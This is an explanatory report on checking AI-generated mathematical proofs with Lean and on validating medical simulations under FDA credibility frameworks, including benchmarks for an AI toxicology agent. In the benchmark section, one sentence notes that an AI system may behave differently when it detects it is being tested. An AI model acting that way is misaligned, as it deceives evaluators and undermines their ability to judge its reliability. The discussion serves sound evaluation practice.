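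*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Under heavy human supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, along with a proof that it is consistent if standard set theory is. A false proof would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses. Medical modellers get similar protection when several groups solve the same problem, but they seldom have five programs that can each check the same work in full.

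### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs. In the late 2000s they reduced the question to a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

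f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. For x₄ it is 0.5² = 0.25, and for x₃ it is 0.01. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, at least one has an influence no smaller than some fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree.

If a quantum computer looks at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the most influential bit until the polynomial barely varies. If the conjecture holds, this takes few readings for most inputs.

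Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. Aaronson had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong, which was a reason to value the certificate. The experts included four researchers who had proved a special case in August and then wrote an exposition of the full proof. They could see how it extended earlier ideas, which a certificate doesn't show. When OpenAI's results came out, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that some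 had Lean certificates but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

People also had to work out what the theorem meant, and some got it wrong. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which most researchers in the field hadn't expected to exist. It doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, for example. Domingos drew a false conclusion from a correct theorem, so checking the proof again would not have exposed his mistake.

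### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the force that binds the particles inside atomic nuclei. Its predictions work well, but for decades nobody could prove that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave five outside experts a proof that it is. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026), *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

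The committee consisted of Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that on November 3 they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They did not need to check the logic line by line.

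Douglas and colleagues justify that choice of priorities in their statement of November 25. For a problem like this, they write, a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." At first the two did not quite match. OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the committee found it a bit too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them, which showed that it had been Yang–Mills theory all along.

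The committee took weeks over this, while the much longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified in a day. The main difference was that Mathlib already had a trusted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, whereas the experts had to decide what a correct statement would be for Yang–Mills theory. A company that wants a quick verdict on an AI-generated proof should therefore have experts agree on the formal statement before the AI system starts work.

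The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction is based on. Lean can list a proof's axioms and the library theorems it uses, but it can't identify whose ideas a human or an AI system borrowed. Proper credit is a matter of fairness, and it also helps with checking because reviewers can see which earlier papers to read and which researchers are best able to spot a problem.

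Some mathematicians and physicists objected that the committee was withholding the proof while it worked. The committee still favours a short, fixed delay so that a proof can be published with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But it accepted that it shouldn't set such a policy for itself and released OpenAI's remaining material at once, marked as unassessed.

### What a correct calculation leaves open

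A proof assistant such as Lean can't usefully check most medical evidence. An agent could write its argument about the liver in Lean, but it would have to assume the crucial facts, for instance that the animals received a dose comparable to the human dose and that liver cells in a dish react as a liver does. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from those assumptions but not that they are true, which is what a toxicologist would mainly want to know. Writing the argument in Lean might still be worthwhile for a high-risk decision because it would force the agent to list every assumption.

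Of the regulators' practices, verification carries over best to AI-generated evidence, at least where there is code or a formal argument to check. In mathematics it has become stricter than anything regulators require. However, it also covers less than any of their other practices. The simulated heart valve had a numerical error of about 1.2%, but if the leaflets are stiffer in the equations than in reality, the predicted pressure drop could be wrong by far more. A finer grid would only bring the company closer to the exact solution of the wrong equations. To find the mistake, someone has to measure the pressure across a real valve.

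## Validation: comparing the model with measurements and judging how far the comparison reaches

The company first has to choose a setting in which to measure the pressure across a real valve. Engineers could mount a valve in a laboratory rig or implant one in a sheep, or doctors could take readings from patients who already have one. Modellers call the source of the measurements the comparator, and Viceconti and colleagues stress that validation is impossible without one.

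### Building a fair test

On a laboratory bench, engineers control the flow and can put sensors almost anywhere. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (Aycock, Battisti and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that predicts badly under these easy conditions is unlikely to predict well in a body. Success on the bench is weaker evidence than failure, because a body is much more complicated. Cadavers have realistic anatomy, but their tissue no longer behaves quite like living tissue. Animals are alive, but their anatomy differs from ours. Patients are the closest match but the hardest to measure. A scan usually shows the shape of an organ but not its stiffness, and extra measurements may mean a longer procedure or more radiation.

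A company can also compare statistics from a group of virtual patients with those from a real group. This avoids matching individuals, but the averages may agree even if the model's predictions are too high for half the patients and too low for the rest.

Santiago, Butakoff and colleagues (2022), in *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, tested a simulation of a heart pump, an implant that helps a failing left ventricle move blood. They compared it with a silicone ventricle in a tank of water, with pig valves and a mixture of glycerol and saline instead of blood. A piston made the ventricle beat in two ways, and the pump was either off or running at 8,000 or 11,000 revolutions per minute, which gave six experiments. The team built the simulation from the same computer drawing as the silicone ventricle, so a difference in shape couldn't explain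 a mismatch. But the flow meters were accurate only to within 10%, so the experiments could hardly show that the simulation was right to within 2%.

The measurements also have to be independent of the data used to build the model, a requirement Pathmanathan included when defining validation in the FDA webinar. Modellers often calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until its output fits some data. A physicist whose equation gave 71.9 °C for the coffee after ten minutes could match the measured 66 °C by raising k from 0.03 to 0.042, but that agreement wouldn't test the equation, because the measurement was used to choose k. A reading after twenty minutes, when the adjusted equation predicts 50.2 °C, would test it. The coffee would probably be warmer than predicted, because the heat lost to evaporation falls faster than the temperature gap between the coffee and the room, and a constant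 k can't reproduce that.

Engineers can make the same mistake with an implant. Aycock and colleagues warn that if engineers tune a metal's parameters to match the overall force on a device, the model may still be wrong about the stress at individual points, which is where cracks start.

Knowing the right answer can also influence the people who run the simulation. As a precaution, the analysts running the simulations in a planned validation study should not see the bench results, according to a summary of the FDA's 2023 guidance by RegDesk, a regulatory-software company.

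The company also has to decide how closely the model must match the measurements, preferably before it sees the results. Musuamba and colleagues recommend setting goals at the start, such as acceptance criteria with a scientific rationale. The acceptable difference should depend on the decision the model will inform, as with the numerical error in the valve simulation.

### Eight categories of evidence

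The FDA slides from the webinar list the 2023 guidance's eight categories of evidence, which the table applies to an artificial heart valve.

| Category | Example for a heart valve |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | The program solves a flow problem with a known answer correctly |
| 2. Model calibration | After engineers tune the leaflet stiffness, the output fits their data |
| 3. Bench test validation | The predicted pressure drop matches readings from a laboratory rig |
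| 4. In vivo validation | It matches readings from individual animals or patients |
| 5. Population-based validation | Results across the virtual patients vary as they do in real patients |
| 6. Emergent model behaviour | The simulation reproduces a known effect that nobody programmed into it |
| 7. Model plausibility | Experts give reasons for accepting the equations and assumptions |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification for the intended use | Engineers estimate the error and uncertainty in the simulations that will inform the decision |

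The FDA's numbering of its categories of evidence is not a ranking. The FDA recommends that a submission cover code verification, numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce real-world behaviour. To show that ability, it accepts calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility as alternatives to validation. A company could therefore submit a model that it had never validated, although RegDesk notes that a company relying on calibration would have to justify doing so in light of the model risk.

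That seems reasonable for a low-risk model, but the three substitutes are weaker evidence than a validation test because they are less likely to show that the model is wrong. Engineers keep tuning the model until its output fits, and they can choose which emergent effects to report.

### How model risk sets the level of rigour

The V&V 40 standard divides the work into credibility factors, such as the number of samples in a bench test or the accuracy of the instruments. For each factor, the company draws up a scale of increasing rigour and chooses a target grade based on the model risk. In the FDA's example, the lowest grade is a single sample, the middle grade is several samples but too few for statistics, and the top grade is a statistically relevant number. The middle grade could be enough for a medium-risk model. If the risk falls between two grades, Pathmanathan suggested choosing the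 higher one by default, but a company may argue for another.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, graded 23 factors for a model of a metal plate that holds a broken rib together. They considered two uses of the model. In the first, the simulation would be the only evidence that a plate with more screw holes was still strong enough. In the second, it would supplement bench tests of plates with a new curve. The consequence of a wrong decision was medium in both, but the model's influence was high in the first and medium in the second. Park and Lee carried out the checks at the stricter level for both uses, and accepted errors of up to 10% for the second.

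Park and Lee set the top grade as their target for the rigour of the comparison, which meant including the uncertainties of both the model and the experiment. They set the bottom grade as their target for the number and range of test conditions, because they examined only one condition, a standard bending test.

The model agreed with that test to within 5%. It then predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%, but nobody tested a real plate with the extra holes. Because 0.2% is much smaller than an error of up to 5%, the conclusion depends on the error being nearly the same for both designs and cancelling out. That is plausible because the plates are so similar, but the model leaves out the screw threads inside the holes, so each extra hole introduces another simplification. Bending one real plate with the extra holes would be a cheap way to settle the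 question, and Park and Lee agree that an experiment would complement the prediction.

*Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling* (Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues, 2022) points out that the standard also leaves companies to write the scales themselves. A company can define the grades, choose its target and judge whether it has met it. As its main safeguard, the FDA recommends that companies explain why the planned evidence would be enough, and ask the agency for feedback, before they do the work. In the guidance's abstract, the FDA complains that submissions often lack a clear rationale for the model's credibility.

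### Agreement within the noise

A model can agree with an experiment and still not be accurate enough. Consider a blood warmer, which heats stored blood before a transfusion. Cold blood can chill the patient, and overheating destroys red cells, so errors in both directions matter. Suppose a simulation predicts that the blood will leave the warmer at 41.0 °C and a thermometer reads 40.0 °C. The error is:

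E = 41.0 − 40.0 = 1.0 °C

Neither number is exact. A grid study puts the numerical uncertainty at 0.3 °C. Nobody knows the precise flow rate or starting temperature of the blood, and when engineers run the simulation many times with plausible values, the answers vary by 0.8 °C. The thermometer adds 0.6 °C. If all these figures are standard deviations and the errors are independent, they combine as a root sum of squares:

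u = √(0.3² + 0.8² + 0.6²) = √1.09 ≈ 1.04 °C

The error is slightly smaller than the combined uncertainty, so the disagreement could be noise. Park and Lee made a similar comparison by dividing error by uncertainty, and counted a value below 1 as support for their model.

But failing to detect an error doesn't show that the error is small. The model's true error probably lies within two uncertainties of E, between −1.1 and 3.1 °C. If the largest acceptable error for the decision is 2 °C, the company hasn't shown that the model is good enough.

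Judged by the ratio alone, a model can even look better when the measurements are worse. With a thermometer uncertain by 3 °C, the combined uncertainty would be 3.1 °C and the ratio would fall from 0.96 to 0.32, so the model would seem to pass more easily. But the upper end of the range would rise to 7.2 °C. A reader who sees only that a model "agrees within uncertainty" should ask how large the uncertainty was.

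A finer grid would hardly help here. Without any numerical error, the upper end would still be 3.0 °C. Even if the company halved all three uncertainties and the 1.0 °C difference remained, the upper end would be 2.04 °C, just over the limit. The company would do better to look for the cause of the difference, which might be heat escaping from the tubing.

Estimating the effect of uncertain inputs can take a lot of computing because the model has to be run many times. The runs by Santiago and colleagues would have taken a single processor core more than a century, though a supercomputer finished them in about three weeks. Such runs also don't cover the uncertainty that comes from the model's own assumptions. If the equations leave out the heat lost from the tubing, varying the flow rate won't reveal the omission. Viceconti and colleagues add that a more complex model isn't necessarily more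 credible, since it usually needs more parameters, some of them very uncertain.

### Going beyond the tested conditions

Applicability is the hardest part of the assessment, because people most want to use a model in situations where nobody has taken the measurements needed to validate it. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a hip implant. Engineers may validate the model by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a bench, but the company wants to know how living bone will remodel around the implant in patients of many shapes.

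That example has two gaps. The conditions differ, and so does the quantity, since strain is not remodelling. The heart-pump simulation has a similar gap. Santiago and colleagues ultimately want to predict where blood will stagnate, because stagnant blood can clot, but they compared only the average and maximum flows through the pump and the aorta. A simulation could get those flows right and still be wrong about where the blood moves slowly.

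The six experiments also showed that the simulation was more accurate in the middle of the tested range than at its extremes. An engineer who had tested only the middle would have overestimated its accuracy at the extremes.

Some extrapolation is still reasonable when the model is built on physics. Suppose a physicist has validated the cooling equation, with the right value of k, in a room at 20 °C and wants to use it on a terrace at 5 °C. The equation specifies how heat loss depends on the surrounding temperature, and the cup hasn't changed. With k at 0.03, the coffee should be at 68.0 °C after ten minutes on the terrace, compared with 71.9 °C in the room. The café's machine-learning model contains no information about the effect of the surrounding temperature if every cup in its data cooled in the same room.

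The physicist assumes that the same law holds in both places and that k stays the same. A person can check each assumption separately and think of ways it might fail. For example, a wind on the terrace would carry heat away faster and raise k. Extrapolating is still risky, but known physics helps an expert work out where to look for errors.

### Testing the parts before the whole

Aycock and colleagues recommend a hierarchical approach to simulated trials, in which engineers validate each part before the whole. For the heart valve, they would first test the simulated valve in a simple rig and the simulated aorta separately, perhaps against cadaver tissue. They would then combine the two and compare the result with a real valve in a silicone copy of a patient's aorta, or in an animal. Two models that work well alone may still fail together, for example because the company has misjudged the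 friction between metal and tissue.

A company also needs to check separately that its group of virtual patients resembles real patients. If people with wide aortas also tend to have stiff ones, a company that samples width and stiffness independently will create some virtual patients with combinations that are rare in real people. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that the clinical literature has little information on such correlations, so companies that rely on it will probably sample independently anyway.

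A simulated trial also needs rules for how a surgeon would place the valve. The company can test these by predicting the valve's position before real operations and comparing it with the actual position. The hardest part is often the formula that turns a pressure into something patients care about, such as a hospital stay. If this link is only a hypothesis, the company needs one set of clinical data to establish it and another to test it. Aycock and colleagues suggest planning ahead so that the animal studies and small early trials that device makers run anyway can supply much of the data.

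The main benefit of testing the parts separately is that errors are less likely to cancel out unnoticed. Suppose the simulated leaflets are too stiff, which adds 3 mmHg to the pressure drop, and the simulated aorta is too wide, which removes 3 mmHg. The total will be right for the patients in the test but wrong for others. Separate tests would expose both errors and so help ensure that the model gives the "right answer for the right reasons."

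Aycock and colleagues think that if all the parts have passed rigorous tests, a company may be able to skip rigorous validation of the complete trial, depending on the risk. That is hard to reconcile with their warning that good parts don't guarantee a good combination, so a company should probably skip this validation only when the risk is low.

### A model of patients on ventilators

In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) took a computer model of a patient connected to a ventilator through all nine steps of the FDA's device framework. Patients coming off a ventilator need to return gradually to breathing for themselves, and software can manage this by adjusting the pressure as they improve. The team wanted to know whether the model was good enough for trying out such software before clinical tests.

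Steps 1 to 3 lead to the risk rating. The team rated the model's influence as medium because the company would also have bench tests and clinical data. It rated the consequence of a wrong decision as low, partly because later tests would catch a mistake. Together, these ratings gave a medium-low risk.

That appears to count the later tests twice. The FDA tells companies, in both its device guidance and its AI draft, to judge the consequence without considering how they use the model. A low consequence rating is easy to defend if the decision is only whether to continue to the next round of tests. But when the team rated influence, it described the decision as whether the software is safe for patients, and a mistake about that could be serious.

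In steps 4 to 6, a company chooses its evidence, sets goals and judges whether the plan is adequate. The team planned five comparisons with published data and four supplementary tests. A result would pass if it lay within a 90% confidence interval or had an average error of 10% or less. Where neither rule applied, a well-reasoned justification would be enough. The 10% limit is a general one. A limit derived from the decision would depend on how large an error would make the software change the pressure at the wrong moment.

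Step 7 is running the comparisons. The model passed all five, which covered gas exchange, the control of breathing and mismatches between the patient's efforts and the machine's action. It also reproduced a known effect that nobody had programmed into it, in which air stays trapped in the lungs when a patient with narrowed airways breathes fast.

The most direct test used recordings from four real patients. The team fitted the model to the first part of each recording, froze the parameters and predicted the rest. The table gives the typical error in lung volume for each patient and compares it with the size of that patient's normal breath.

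| Patient | Feature of the test | Error (mL) | Share of a normal breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ventilator's baseline pressure dropped | 117.6 | 15% |
| 2 | The prediction covered about eight minutes | 81.2 | 10% |
| 3 | Reference case | 41.5 | 6% |
| 4 | The carbon dioxide signal was distorted | 21.4 | 7% |

The error was largest when the ventilator's settings changed, which matters because the software works by changing a pressure, though a different one. The test also shows only that the model can predict the next few minutes for a patient it has already been fitted to, which is easier than doing so for a new patient.

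For Patient 4, the predicted carbon dioxide differed noticeably from the measured value, and the team blamed the measurement. They had good reason to, since the lung volume stayed accurate and no recorded setting had changed, but they couldn't identify the cause from the recordings. A rule written in advance for rejecting measurements would make such a judgement more convincing.

Step 8 is to judge whether the evidence is enough. The team gave the model an applicability score by averaging four categories:

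(2 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2.5

A score above 2.3 counted as good. The score covered population-based validation, calibration, plausibility and emergent behaviour, but left out in vivo validation, where the evidence was thinnest. Among the individual tests, the review of plausibility got the highest average grade, 3.29, and the test on real patients got the lowest, 1.58. The team wisely treats the scores as a supplement to overall judgement.

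Step 9 is the report, in which the team is unusually candid about having done only basic checks of the code. The validation results hold only if the program is correct, and the team will have to re-evaluate them after full verification. The conclusion that the model is fit for its purpose is therefore premature, even for a medium-low risk, and a reader could not have known that without the disclosure.

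### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

In a 1994 *Science* article, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can fully validate a model of a natural system. Proof requires a closed system, such as arithmetic, in which the rules and starting points are completely known. Natural systems are open, because some inputs are always missing or uncertain and outside influences can intervene.

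A model can agree with observations and still be wrong. If it predicts that a thermometer will read 40 °C and the thermometer does, a different model might have predicted the same value, or two errors might have cancelled out. Oreskes and her co-authors concluded that observations can confirm a model only to some degree, and they objected to the word "validated" because it suggests more.

The argument is sound, and it applies to medicine because a patient is also an open system. Regulators largely avoid the problem by asking for less than a true model. The maker of the blood warmer has to show only that the model's error is below 2 °C under stated conditions, and measurements can support that claim directly. The objection applies again when the company relies on the model in untested conditions, where no measurement shows that the error stays small. Validating the model's parts and relying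 on known physics make a large, unexpected error less likely, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Benchmarks and leaked answers

Researchers can test an AI-written simulation or a trained model against measurements in the usual way, and the FDA's draft guidance on AI calls for test data that are independent of the development data. The agent's report about the liver is much harder to test, because nobody yet knows whether the compound is harmful.

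A plausible argument from a language model shouldn't count for much, because the model has learned from a great deal of scientific writing and can produce one for a false conclusion too. When experts judged the ventilator model's equations plausible, by contrast, they were assessing known physiology.

The closest thing to a validation test for the agent is a benchmark, a set of tasks with known answers. The company could choose 200 older drugs with known effects on the liver, give the agent only the evidence available before each drug's first human trial, and count how often it reached the right conclusion. The drugs would be the test samples, and their known effects would be the comparator.

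The agent's training data may already contain the answers. Troglitazone was a diabetes drug whose maker withdrew it from the American market in 2000 after cases of liver failure, and the training data of a model trained on medical literature almost certainly includes reports of this. If the agent predicts that troglitazone is dangerous, it may be repeating those reports instead of reasoning. Removing the drug's name may not help, since the chemical structure also identifies it.

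Even partial leakage can badly distort a score. Suppose the agent has memorized the answers for 120 of the 200 drugs and is right about 70% of the others. It will get 120 + 56 = 176 right, or 88%. The company would then expect it to get 12% of new compounds wrong, when the true figure is about 30%.

If developers try twenty versions of an agent on the same benchmark and keep the best, they have in effect calibrated the agent to the benchmark. Its score is then no longer independent evidence, even if the agent has memorised none of the answers. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

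The best protection is to test the agent on results that don't exist yet. The company could have it make predictions about compounds that are about to enter trials, store the predictions where nobody can change them, and wait for the results. This resembles keeping the bench results from the analysts, but it is slow and produces few cases. If the agent were right about 54 of 60 compounds, it would score 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%. That interval covers error rates from one in twenty to one in five, a difference that matters a great deal for a high-risk decision.

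Even a clean benchmark leaves open whether its results apply to new cases. The physicist could take the cooling equation from the room and use it on the terrace because the same law held in both places. But no equation links the 60 compounds to the next one, which may damage the liver by a mechanism that none of them shared. This matters most for discoveries, which by definition differ from the cases with known answers.

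### What a broad record of success is worth

Defenders of AI-generated evidence can reasonably reply that people trust an experienced toxicologist without an equation linking past cases to the next one, because the toxicologist has been right about many different problems. An AI system that succeeds on many types of fresh questions in chemistry, statistics and medicine has probably learned methods that work generally, such as weighing conflicting studies or noticing a confounding factor. Memorising answers couldn't explain such a record. Those methods would then give some of the reason to trust the system on new questions that shared physics gives for a simulation.

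This argument is a serious one, and it gets stronger as the tests become more varied. But its strength depends on how independent the tests are, and benchmarks have a lot in common. Their questions usually have clear answers that experts already know, so a system could do well on all of them and still be overconfident when the evidence is thin.

Statisticians have a simple formula for the value of overlapping evidence. If n tests all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this number of independent tests:

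n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9, so twenty good scores would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for a new scientific question, but it is unlikely to be zero.

A broad record also describes an average. It can justify a low-stakes use, such as choosing which of five compounds to make first, but it can't show whether the report on a particular compound is wrong. A company needs to know that before it gives the compound to volunteers.

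Developers can make the record more informative by borrowing the engineers' methods. They could test the agent on compounds less and less like familiar drugs and see how quickly its accuracy falls, much as Santiago and colleagues tested the extremes as well as the middle. They could also test the parts of the agent's work separately before testing its overall conclusions. A librarian could check whether it finds the relevant studies, and a toxicologist could check whether it reads the doses correctly.

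For a high-risk decision, the company should also test the conclusion itself. If the agent argues that the compound is safe because liver cells break it down quickly, a laboratory can add the compound to liver cells and measure how fast it disappears. Slow breakdown would refute the argument, however good the agent's record. If breakdown is fast, that step is supported, but the company would still have to find out whether the breakdown products are harmful.

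## Cases in which simulation replaced or repeated an experiment

Companies can now skip certain experiments because a regulator accepted a simulation instead. Other well-known simulations have never replaced an experiment, but repeated a human trial whose result was already public to test whether a computer would reach the same answer. A few others supported an application alongside other evidence. These cases are not all the same kind of success, because reproducing one old trial does not earn a model the trust needed to replace an experiment.

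Most of the device examples come from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who picked eight simulated trials to show the variety of possible methods. They didn't survey the field, so we can't tell from their examples how often simulation works.

### An insulin simulator in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject or pump it. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar within hours. An "artificial pancreas" automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm works out a dose every few minutes and a pump delivers it.

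In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of algorithms for closed-loop diabetes control. Kovatchev, who helped develop the simulator, reports in *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018) that nobody has since used animals to design such an algorithm.

The 2008 model follows glucose and insulin through the body with 13 differential equations and 26 free parameters. The developers sampled the parameters jointly, which preserves correlations between them, to create 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They also simulated the errors of the sensor and the pump. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that one patient's day of treatment takes under two seconds to simulate, so a developer can try an algorithm on all 300 virtual patients in about ten minutes.

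The same review warns that good performance in the simulator doesn't guarantee good performance in people. The simulator is useful for ruling out bad algorithms and for testing extreme situations. The FDA's acceptance was similarly narrow, because an algorithm that passed still had to go through human trials, first in hospitals and later in patients' homes. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development: Virtual Patients, Applications, and Regulatory Convergence* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that six algorithms have reached clinical practice since the acceptance, and that two of them have clearance in both the United States and Europe.

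### The simulator's mistake about low blood sugar

The version that the FDA accepted underestimated low blood sugar. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the simulator's developers corrected this in 2013 by changing how insulin acts once glucose falls below a threshold and by adding glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The original error was dangerous because an algorithm that gave slightly too much insulin would have looked safer in the simulator than it was.

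Glucose readings from real people were needed to show that the model predicted too few episodes of low blood glucose. More virtual patients would not have exposed the problem, because they would have used the same equations as the first 300.

The 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator had another fault that was easier to spot. The same meal produced an identical glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains. Real patients respond to insulin differently over the day, and the developers added this variation in 2017.

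The FDA's decision was reasonable despite both faults, because staff in the first hospital trials could treat a sudden episode of low blood sugar. If the FDA had also accepted the 2008 version of the simulator in place of those trials, patients at home might have been the first to discover the error.

### Heating near a metal implant

Researchers can't ethically test on people how much an MRI scanner heats the tissue around an implant such as a pacemaker's wire. Engineers therefore combine models of the scanner, the implant and the body. They solve Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, to find the specific absorption rate (SAR), which is the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue. A second equation converts this into a temperature rise θ:

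ρc ∂θ/∂t = k∇²θ + ρ·SAR − wθ

Here ρ is the density of the tissue, c its heat capacity and k its thermal conductivity. The first term on the right describes heat spreading into neighbouring tissue, and the last describes heat carried away by the blood.

Suppose the hottest spot absorbs 10 watts per kilogram during a 15-minute scan, and c is 3,500 joules per kilogram per degree. An engineer who leaves out both forms of cooling gets:

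θ = 10 × 900 / 3,500 ≈ 2.6 °C

The true temperature rise at that spot must be less than 2.6 °C. If a rise of 2.6 °C would be safe, the engineer doesn't need to know exactly how fast the blood flows there, which is hard to measure and varies between patients.

The usual set of 15 virtual patients is based on 12 real people of both sexes and different ages and sizes. One woman appears at several stages of pregnancy. Each virtual body contains more than 300 tissues with their own electrical properties. This set can't represent everyone with a pacemaker, especially as the wire can take many routes through the body, so the engineers have to look for bad cases deliberately.

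Pathmanathan and colleagues describe this kind of simulation as well established. It is part of ISO 10974, an international technical specification for active implants, and companies use it to show that heating stays within safe limits.

### Predicting what happens when patients combine drugs

Enzymes in the liver break down many drugs. If a second drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the first, the first can build up to a toxic level. Companies test the most important combinations in volunteers, but they can't test every one. Regulators sometimes instead accept a physiologically based model, which represents the body as organs connected by blood flow and calculates how much of the drug each organ receives and removes.

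The central idea fits into one line. If the enzyme normally removes a fraction f of the drug, a blocking drug at concentration I raises the total exposure by this factor:

exposure ratio = 1 / [f / (1 + I/K) + (1 − f)]

K is the blocker concentration at which the enzyme works at half its normal speed. Suppose the company thinks f is 0.9. The formula then gives 8.5 times the normal exposure for a strong blocker (I = 50K) and 2.5 times for a moderate one (I = 2K).

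If f were 0.95, the strong blocker would raise exposure 14.6 times, but the moderate one would raise it only 2.7 times. A volunteer study with the strong blocker would therefore give a precise estimate of f, and any remaining error would hardly affect the prediction for the moderate blocker. Predicting the strong blocker's effect from a study of the moderate one would be much riskier. The study could barely distinguish a 2.5-fold increase in exposure from a 2.7-fold one, so the company would have to guess whether the strong blocker raised exposure 8 times or 15.

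The FDA accepted a prediction in the safer direction, from a strong blocker to moderate ones, for ibrutinib, a blood-cancer drug approved in 2013. The strong blocker had raised exposure to the drug 24-fold in volunteers. For two moderate blockers, the original American label gave simulated increases of 6- to 9-fold and advised doctors to reduce the dose. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have since issued guidelines for this type of model. Musuamba and colleagues call these guidelines pioneering among the rules for models based on biological mechanisms.

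### Pacemaker tines that must not break

Medtronic's Micra is a pacemaker that fits entirely inside the heart. Four springy metal hooks, called tines, hold it in place until tissue grows around it. Every heartbeat bends them, so they could crack from fatigue. A clinical trial is a poor way to study this because cracks may take years to appear.

Medtronic calculated the stress in a tine with a detailed mechanical model, then repeatedly sampled how much a heart might bend it and how much bending the metal could survive. The "virtual patient" consists only of the movements imposed on the tines, with no anatomy. The study included 50 million simulations, and researchers used images from patients in a real trial to confirm the failure rate.

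Running 50 million simulations helps estimate the rates of rare events. If none of 1,000 real patients has a fracture, statisticians can rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. Simulation can estimate much lower rates, but more runs reduce only the random error. If Medtronic had overestimated the metal's strength by 10%, every run would have contained the same mistake.

The FDA approved Micra in 2016 after a clinical trial of the whole device. The simulation and laboratory data together supported one part of the application. This account comes from a review that Medtronic staff co-wrote, so it is not an independent judgement of how well the model worked.

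### A breast-imaging trial without women

A mammogram is a flat X-ray image of the breast. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in layers. Siemens ran a human trial from 2012 to 2016 to win approval for its tomosynthesis system as a replacement for mammography. The trial recruited about 400 women, who had both examinations and so received extra radiation. Thirty-one radiologists read the images from 326 of the women.

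FDA researchers then repeated the trial on a computer in a project called VICTRE, which Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) describe in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*. They generated 2,986 virtual women with breasts of different sizes and densities. They inserted lesions in about two-thirds of them, either a spiky mass or a cluster of calcifications (tiny calcium deposits). They simulated the X-rays and had 30 computer programs judge whether a lesion was present at a given spot.

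Both trials measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with a lesion more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The table shows how much tomosynthesis changed the AUC.

| Lesions | Simulated trial | Human trial | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.059 | +0.043 | 0.9 |
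| Masses | +0.090 | +0.065 | 1.3 |
| Calcifications | +0.027 | −0.047 | 2.3 |

The last column divides the difference between the trials by their combined standard error. For calcifications, that is:

(0.027 + 0.047) / √(0.004² + 0.032²) ≈ 2.3

The simulation did well overall and for masses. For calcifications, the two trials gave opposite results, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The human trial included just 29 calcified lesions, so it doesn't prove that tomosynthesis is worse at finding them. Still, Badano and colleagues call the results consistent because the benefit was larger for masses in both trials, which is a generous reading. They also write that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly" detects calcifications better, but the simulation can't justify that certainty when its result conflicts with the only human comparison.

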